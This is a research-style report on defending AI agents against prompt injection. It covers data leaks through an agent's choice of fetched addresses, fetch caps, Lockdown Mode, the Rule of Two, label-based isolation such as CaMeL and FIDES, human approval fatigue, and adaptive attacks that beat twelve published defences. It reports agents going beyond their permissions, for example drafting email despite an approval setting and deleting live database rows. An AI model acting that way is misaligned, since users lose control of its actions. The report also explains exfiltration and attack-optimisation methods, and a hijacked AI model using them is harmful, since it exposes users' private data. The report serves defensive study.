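Capping the number of fetches, k, is the most direct way to limit what an agent can reveal through its choices, because the maximum leak is proportional to k. Reducing the number of addresses, N, has less effect because the leak grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 1,000 addresses to 36 reduces the maximum leak per fetch only from about 10 bits to 5.

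A cap of five fetches would have protected most of the details in Paul's test, and it would protect more than half of a 128-bit access key even if the attacker had 1,000 addresses. It would not protect an arrival date or a six-digit login code, as the table above shows. A much lower cap would make the hotel agent useless, because it has to open at least three hotels' pages and probably several more to find the prices.

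Anthropic's API lets developers cap the number of fetches with a setting called max_uses, but there is no default cap. The cap applies to one turn, meaning the agent's work in response to one user message. A six-turn conversation with a cap of five therefore allows 30 fetches, about as many as Paul's site needed. Managed Agents don't offer this cap. A limit on the whole session, which Lan and colleagues also recommend, would match the risk better.

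Rehberger suggests banning repeat visits, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second visit doesn't reach the server. These measures could hinder an agent that spells out data with a fixed set of pages, because it will often need the same page again. But with 36 addresses and five fetches, a ban lowers the maximum leak only from 25.8 bits to 25.4. It still allows 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 sequences, about 45 million, which is three quarters of the number possible without a ban.

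A ban on repeat fetches matters more over long sessions. After 36 fetches, the agent would have used every address, and the total leak could not exceed about 138 bits, compared with 186 if repeats were allowed. The ban would barely restrict an attacker with a few hundred indexed pages. It would have had no effect in Paul's test, because each page supplied new links.

Caching within a session has roughly the same effect as a ban on repeat visits, because the server receives only the first request for each page. It reduces the leak further if requests also arrive in an unpredictable order, which Rehberger identified as an obstacle for attackers in 2023. An attacker who learns which five of 36 pages the agent visited, but not in what order, gets at most 18.5 bits of information. A copy that the company made before the conversation protects more, because even the first visit doesn't reach the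 attacker's server. Agents that browse only stored pages rely on this. Anthropic's fetch tool returns cached pages by default, but developers can turn this off in newer versions, and a page that isn't in the cache still requires a live request.

Software could also look for suspicious patterns across requests. *The Read-Only Lie* proposes flagging rapid series of fetches from the same site in which each address is slightly longer than the last. Someone reading multi-page documentation can produce a similar pattern, so the post suggests combining several signals to reduce false alarms. This might have caught Paul's test before it finished, but a leak that took only two or three fetches would look like ordinary browsing.

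None of these measures stops the agent from revealing information by whether and when it visits an address, even if only one address is permitted. *Silent Egress* did not test leaks through timing or host name lookups, so its results do not show whether network controls prevent them.

The largest further reduction comes from combining an address rule with a site limit. *The Read-Only Lie* suggests letting the agent follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. If the hotel agent can visit only the three hotels' own sites, an attacker who plants a review can still influence which pages it opens. But the attacker can't read the hotels' server logs, so they learn nothing from those choices and N is effectively zero.

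This holds only if the attacker cannot see activity on any permitted site. The post lists a June 2026 vulnerability in Claude Code, whose built-in list of approved domains included Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and datasets. This made it possible to send data out through Hugging Face, and the fix was to remove it from the list.

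## Cutting off live access and tools when the risk is high

Rules about sites and addresses restrict how an agent uses a capability. A stricter approach is to remove the capability. An agent that can't make live requests can't leak data through them, and an agent without a payment tool can't pay a fraudster. This works even if nobody recognises the attack, but it also blocks legitimate uses.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

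Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits or disables features that could leak private data. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI designed it for people who face advanced threats, such as executives at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

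In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the agent can't leak data through the addresses it requests, even through its choice of which public pages to open. However, some pages may be missing or out of date.

Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites, and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor can't connect to the network. ChatGPT can still use its memory and any files the user uploads.

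OpenAI says the mode disables these features "deterministically", so planted text can't make ChatGPT lift the restriction. However, this guarantee covers only the listed features. OpenAI warns in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that data may still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Injections in cached pages or uploaded files still reach the model and can make its answers wrong.

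The risk from connected apps depends on the type of account. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and app actions that change something when these conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps stay available. If one of those apps can write, a hijacked ChatGPT might put private information into a shared document that the attacker can open. OpenAI recommends that administrators not enable untrusted apps, and that they let trusted apps write only when they are sure an attacker can't see the result. The mode doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

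In June, Willison (2026) wrote that the mode "looks really good to me". TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers bypassed it in November and gained access to a user's entire chat history. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the leak to a convenience feature that wasn't on the mode's list of restrictions. The design had assumed that the list covered every way data could leak, and fixing one omission doesn't show that it now does.

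Users can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient for someone who needs today's hotel prices, but it removes the protection just when ChatGPT starts reading live websites.

### Losing tools after reading untrusted content

Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions regardless of what ChatGPT has read. An agent's permissions can also depend on its history, so that it loses certain tools once it has read untrusted content.

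Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple framework for this. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader because it also includes actions such as making a booking or deleting a file.

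An agent may switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent could go back online, an injection it had read earlier could make it send out internal data it had read since.

The hotel agent needs the properties in an awkward order, because it has to read the private calendar before it browses the web. The user could avoid this by typing the dates into the request, but the agent would still need personal and payment details to book. Meta's example of a travel assistant keeps properties A and B. It can't visit web addresses that it composed itself, and it asks the user to confirm every reservation or payment, which leaves much of the security to the user.

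The Rule of Two doesn't prevent hijacking. An agent with properties A and C can still follow a planted instruction, and the rule depends on that agent being unable to reach anything valuable. Meta also says the rule isn't enough to prevent less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Labels that decide where data may go

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Information-flow control, a much older technique from computer security, tracks individual pieces of data instead. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

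When software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. Suppose the user allows hotels A, B and C to receive the travel dates, but only hotel A to receive a passport number. The permitted readers of a form containing both are

{user, A, B, C} ∩ {user, A} = {user, A}.

The agent may therefore send the form to hotel A but not to the other two.

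Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision, and it may send data only to recipients permitted to read it. It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's input influenced it, so the software assumes that all of them did. Once the model has read a single hotel review, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

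In its simplest form, this method is secure but very restrictive. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful injections without a defence and none with this method. But even without attacks, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 99% to 38% for banking and from 93% to 20% for Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on it, which the rules forbid.

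### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The agent can keep more of its tools if the model that chooses the actions never reads the untrusted text. Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern for this in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain how ordinary software connects the quarantined model to the privileged one. Suppose the quarantined model finds a hotel's email address on a web page. The software stores the address in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then write a tool call that sends an enquiry to that variable, and the software fills in the address when it makes the call. Instructions hidden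 in the variable never reach the model that has the tools.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), has the privileged model write a program for the whole task in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes its main components. For the hotel task, they would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that gets the dates from the calendar, fetches the three hotels' pages, extracts a price and a rating from each, discards any hotel that costs 150 euros or more, and books the best of the rest.
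2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, tagged with where the data came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs information from a page, the interpreter sends the page to the quarantined model. The planted review may control this model's answer, but the answer only becomes the value of a variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against fixed rules. One rule might allow the booking form to receive the travel dates but nothing else from the calendar.

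The program contains no step that sends an email, so the review can't make the agent send one. But an injection can still misuse the steps the program does contain. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model copies the user's private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. A rule based on the tags can stop this.

### Gaps in the isolation

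A fixed program can still leak information through its choices. Suppose it books one room if the quarantined model answers "yes" and another if it answers "no". An injection could make that answer depend on a private fact, which anyone who sees the booking could then learn. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar leak, which tags miss if they track data but not the program's choices. Costa and colleagues chose not to close this leak in their system because doing so would bar the agent from almost all publicly visible actions after it reads private data.

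An attacker can also influence which steps the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The agents' plans include prepared responses to common situations, such as a cookie notice. In the paper's tests, misleading adverts made the quarantined model misreport what was on the screen, and the agent followed one of its own prepared steps to the wrong place. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, didn't reliably prevent this. CaMeL's rules are also hard to apply to these agents, because the coordinates of a click don't determine what it does.

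The isolation can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a main agent that gets data from one agent and passes it to another in an instruction. The second agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so planted text in the data can change its plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

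In tests of five models on 949 attack cases each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL crossed from one agent to another.

### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of the original CaMeL's utility loss vary. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, say its 2025 AgentDojo results showed much better security than earlier defences, with a fairly modest loss of utility. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues say that defences of this type reduced task completion by up to 30%. The loss in Agent-Sentry's comparison was larger, at about 40 percentage points.

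Costa and colleagues' full system, FIDES, combines labels with the dual-model pattern. It hides a tool result from the planning model only if the result is less trusted than what that model has already read. The planning model chooses its actions one at a time, so unlike CaMeL, it can adjust its plan. It can also open a hidden result if necessary, but it then loses access to tools that require a trusted context. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks.

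| Environment | No defence | Labels alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed more tasks than labels alone did in every environment except travel. The rules allow many travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, if no private data leaks, so hiding the text helped little there. GPT-4o also had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

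Kolluri and colleagues improved on FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules, so it could look for a permitted way to finish the task. Their system, Prudentia, completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for human approval when it ran on o3-mini. FIDES completed 50% and labels alone 36%.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that uses simulated versions of Reddit and the coding site GitLab. Prudentia hid posts and other user-written text but left buttons and text boxes visible. Injections diverted undefended agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. It also completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent in every test. These tasks suited Prudentia unusually well, though, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never had to read the hidden text, whereas an agent choosing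 a hotel has to use the reviews.

More capable models seem to lose less utility. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across Peters-Gill and colleagues' five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced these two models' completion by less than one point more than CaMeL did. GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks in the security test without any added defence, so CaMeL could only benefit such a model against attacks outside that test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show general robustness.

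The defence reduces performance much more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but this figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the protected agent solved 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

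These defences also use more computation. In the same study, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the full history to the planning model at every step. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the added delay makes existing methods of this kind less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

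### What the hotel agent can no longer do

The hotel agent loses something different under each approach. The table assumes a personal ChatGPT account for Lockdown Mode, Meta's travel-assistant design for the Rule of Two, and a policy that treats a booking as a consequential action.

| Approach | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Compare hotels from cached pages, using dates the user types in | Check current prices or make a booking |
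| Rule of Two | Read the calendar and reviews, and prepare a booking | Book or pay without the user's confirmation |
| Labels alone | Read the calendar and compare the hotels | Book after reading a review |
| FIDES | Compare and book while the reviews stay hidden from the planning model | Open a page's hidden text to deal with a surprise, then book |
| CaMeL | Compare and book by following its program | Add a step that the program doesn't include, such as joining a waiting list |

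With labels alone, the user could start a new session and name the chosen hotel, but the agent would have to complete the booking without reading any more untrusted text. FIDES and CaMeL can do the whole task, but the quarantined model reads the price from a web page, so an injection could make it return 120 euros for a room that costs 180. The booking tool should therefore check the amount it is about to pay against the 150-euro limit.

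Neither FIDES nor CaMeL is well suited to a request to do whatever an email says. A CaMeL program can't include tasks that the privileged model hasn't read. FIDES can have the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, but this works only for predictable requests.

### False information and limited damage

The main objection to these systems is that a planted review can still influence which hotel the agent chooses. If the quarantined model may answer only "A", "B" or "C", the attacker can affect at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of what the planning model learns. That is too little to carry an instruction, but enough to pick the hotel that planted the review.

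Reports of zero successful attacks can hide this problem. AgentDojo's scoring code counted 14 successful attacks, all in the travel environment, against an agent with labels and hidden variables but no quarantined model. Costa and colleagues reduced the count to zero after checking the cases by hand. Across their tests, they excluded attempts that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. These exclusions make sense for measuring whether an attacker can take control of the agent's tools, but a user who receives a dishonest hotel recommendation would still consider the attack successful.

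Defenders of these systems reply that the systems limit the damage. An undefended hotel agent that reads a malicious review might send the user's calendar to a stranger or pay a fraudster. With CaMeL and suitable rules, the same review could at worst lead to a poor hotel within the price limit or no booking. This is a large improvement, and it doesn't depend on any model recognising the attack.

Developers can reduce the remaining influence. For product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model process each review and report only fixed categories, such as "good price", which software then combines. In the hotel task, a planted review would count as one review of one hotel and couldn't affect how the agent interprets the others. The attacker would gain no more than by posting an ordinary fake review, but could still post many of them.

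The limit helps more with some tasks than others. If the user asks the agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, an injection can't change the recipient but may change what the manager reads. A stricter rule could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but then the agent couldn't send the summary at all. If the user only wants advice, such as which hotel is quietest, these systems still protect the user's data and accounts but can't guarantee that an injection hasn't skewed the advice.

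## Deciding when to ask the user

Many defences, including SOPGuard and Meta's design for a travel assistant, rely on the user to approve some of the agent's actions. Asking users can help because only they know what they wanted. For example, the action checkers that Yang and colleagues tested often had to guess at rules that a user could have stated.

However, users may not know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A confirmation works best when it describes the action's effect in terms users can compare with what they wanted.

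### When current products ask

| Product | When it asks | What triggers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones | A fixed list of sites |
| Chrome's agent | Before signing in with a stored password | Use of Google's password manager |
| Chrome's agent | Before a purchase, payment, message or similar step | At least partly a model's judgement |
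| ChatGPT | Before opening some links | The address is missing from OpenAI's index of public pages |
| Claude Code's auto mode | After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | A count of blocks |

Chrome decides when to ask for confirmation by the type of action, so users have to confirm legitimate purchases as well as suspicious ones. The hotel agent would probably stop once to sign in and once to pay. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", so it may sometimes go ahead without pausing. When it does pause, it either asks for permission or has the user complete the step. Chrome also shows a log of the agent's work, and the user can take over at any time, but this helps only if the user is watching.

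In its link warning, OpenAI shows the user the address and says that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. Many people would find a long address hard to judge. When OpenAI's software detects that something from the conversation would reach a third party, it can show the user that information and ask for confirmation. A user can recognise their own travel dates, for example, much more easily than they can interpret an address.

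Auto mode asks the user least often, because it returns to manual approval only after the classifier repeatedly blocks actions. This catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions. But if the classifier wrongly approves an action, the user gets no chance to stop it.

Users can't always tell which system they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with the tool set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, while its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking. They conclude that these products often force users to choose between constant prompts and automatic review that users can barely see or control.

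### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported earlier. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed actions if 97% of them were harmless.

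Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Those reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often this setting leads to damage.

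*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved, without close review, at least one of seven types of risky action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could be due to chance.

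Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that warning people about the risks won't be enough to make them read approval prompts.

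### Human reviewers and a classifier on the same commands

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran.

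The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If testers had reviewed every command as a second check on auto mode's classifier, with either able to block a command, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

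Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous commands. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but it's less clear how well the study represents real work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about what the commands would affect. Each person faced only one dangerous prompt, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to support making auto mode the default.

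The study also measured responses to clearly dangerous commands, not prompt injection. An injected action might look like part of the task, such as a payment to a plausible booking site, and both people and the classifier might miss more actions like that. Blocking rates alone don't show that a checker is usable, since one that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, so its high score here probably isn't due to indiscriminate blocking.

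Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

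This comparison draws on real work, but users chose their own mode. People working on important live systems may prefer manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, and their agents have more chances to cause serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two modes differently. The comparison supports the experiment's conclusion but couldn't establish it alone.

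### Fewer questions and clearer ones

People did much better in an experiment with plain-language prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions.

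This is consistent with Anthropic's 13.6%, because the conditions were much easier. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, the session was short, and users should have refused more than a third of the requests. In normal use, harmful requests are rare and users get out of the habit of looking for them. The simulated day suggests that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well when they understand the prompts and have few to read.

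Asking fewer questions didn't help by itself. In a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 54% of the actions that went too far, no better than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, in which case reducing them to ten would make little difference.

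A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other groups. They felt just as much in control as those groups, so a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

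Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to compare with the user's goal than a command is. But users may reject plans because they prefer another method, or because plans contain more to object to, so these figures don't show that users would spot an attack in a plan.

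Approving a web agent's plan also can't replace later confirmations. The hotel agent would present its plan before reading any reviews, so the plan wouldn't include payment details it finds afterwards. Even if the plan was good, the user would still need to check who receives the money.

Asking the user about every action may be less safe than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire. Fewer dangerous actions got through when the system referred 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewers than when it referred all of them. However, the simulation assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it in real people.

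### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

If attention is limited, a defence that needs fewer approvals has an advantage that utility alone doesn't capture. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy, which is the share of consequential actions it can take without human approval while remaining secure. They use two measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each:

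TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer approvals) / (all tasks).

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes two without approval, one with one approval and one with three, and fails the fifth. It needs four approvals in total. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60% and its TCR@3 is 80%.

Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier studies didn't let protected agents ask for approval or require undefended agents to get it. In their own comparison, the undefended agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the protected agents need it only when an action breaks the rules of information-flow control. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

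| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels alone | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. An agent can reduce its approval count by failing at difficult tasks, so approval counts should always appear with completion rates. Here the difference in completion is too small to explain why Prudentia needed only about half as many approvals.

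On WASP, the ordinary agent needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed none, because those tasks never required it to read the untrusted text.

Prudentia can also ask the user to trust a source instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user could endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. This suits a user who has read the email. If the user hasn't, one careless click authorises everything in it, including any item an attacker added, so the request should display the full list. Kolluri and colleagues don't let users give blanket permission to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

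For the security half of the measure, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user stops every harmful action the software refers to them, but Anthropic's testers rarely did so. The ordinary agent is also a fair baseline only if it asks about every consequential action, but many users have turned such prompts off. Still, an agent that asks half as often gives an attacker fewer chances to benefit from a careless approval.

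The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. These figures measure how much autonomy users give their agents, not whether that much is safe.

### What to ask when booking a hotel

The evidence supports a simple procedure for the hotel agent:

1. **Use fixed rules where the answer is already clear.** The software should refuse a payment of 150 euros or more without asking. It should also let the agent read the three hotels' pages without asking.
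2. **Settle foreseeable questions at the start.** Before the agent reads any reviews, the user can say whether the limit covers the whole stay, whether a non-refundable room is acceptable, and whether all three hotels may receive the travel dates.
3. **Ask about exceptions only when they matter.** If a booking leads to an unfamiliar payment site, the agent should first look for another way to pay the hotel. If there is none, the software should show the user the site's address and the page that led to it, and refuse the payment unless the user approves.
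4. **Always confirm the final booking.** It costs money and may be irreversible, and only the user knows whether it is what they wanted.

Ordinary software should build the final confirmation from the tool call itself. If the agent wrote the description, a planted review could influence what the user reads. Kolluri and colleagues also recommend showing where information came from, which for this booking might look like this:

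| Detail | What the user sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel and dates | Hotel B, 12–14 March | Hotel B's page and the user's calendar |
| Total price | 140 euros including tax, under the 150-euro limit | The payment form |
| Payment | Goes to Hotel B's booking service, with its full address | The payment form |
| Cancellation | Free until 10 March | Hotel B's page |
| Personal data sent | Name, email address and card details | The user's profile |
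| Other options | Hotel A for 145 euros, Hotel C for 135 | The other hotels' pages |

Listing the other options gives the user some chance of noticing a rigged comparison. If the agent rejected Hotel C because of noise, the screen could link to the review containing that claim, though the user would still have to decide whether to believe it.

The developer can test the screen much as Anthropic tested its prompts, by changing one detail in some bookings and counting how many testers refuse the altered bookings. Some changes should be subtle, such as a fake payment site with a plausible name, and some should come late in a long session. If most testers approve the fake site, the developer should restrict payments to known services instead of relying on users to check the address.

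## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

A developer who tests the hotel agent's confirmation screen with altered bookings learns only how people respond to those alterations, but a real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs or optimises the attack to get past it. Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed collection often do much worse against adaptive attacks.

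### Designing the test

The test should start from specific harms, because testers can't reliably score something as vague as "the agent was hijacked". For the hotel agent, these could be a payment to anyone except the chosen hotel, or private calendar details reaching an outside server. Each harm needs its own score, so that an attack that achieves only one, as often happened with AgentDojo's Paris booking, doesn't count as a failure.

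Testers should use records of the agent's tool calls and their effects to decide whether the harm occurred, since an agent can leak data and still give a normal answer. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents from the UK's AI Security Institute, does this safely by running the agent in a container with no network connection and planting fake secrets there, known as canaries. If the agent reveals a canary, testers have clear evidence of a leak without exposing real data.

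An agent that refused every task would also resist every attack, so the test needs to measure utility too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a defence to do well on three measures: attack success rate, utility under attack and utility on clean inputs. CodeIPI includes 10 harmless samples alongside 35 injected ones, and reports no false positives. Ten samples are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a defence that wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless inputs would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten.

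The defence's developers should not see the attacks beforehand, or they may fix those particular weaknesses and leave similar ones open. The attackers should know how the defence works, and should be able to watch what the agent does, revise the attack and try again, up to a limit the testers set in advance. The results should include both the share of individual attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within the limit, because the two can differ greatly.

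A real attacker could have conditions this favourable, because anyone can get a copy of a public product such as Chrome or Claude Code and practise on it privately. The eventual victim would have no record of the failed attempts.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. The defences fall into four groups:

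- **Prompting:** Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. RPO adds a safety prompt that software has optimised against known attacks.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text for attacks.
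- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret while it reads the suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls, MELON concludes that the content prompted them.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model. The other ten defences address prompt injection. Of these, MELON is the closest to an intent check, because it tests whether an action depends on the user's request.

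Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences in four ways, all using the same basic loop. The attacker proposed some text, scored how well it worked against the defended model, kept the most promising versions and revised them. The first method used the model's gradients to choose changes to the text. The second used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model made five attempts per session and updated its weights according to the results. The third was a genetic search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions based on earlier attempts and a second model rated each one from 1 to 10. The fourth was a contest between human attackers.

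For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attacks sometimes raised their scores without achieving the goal.

The search ran on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries for each, and succeeded in a case if any query worked. The fixed attack in the table is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

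| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack | Search | Search against GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
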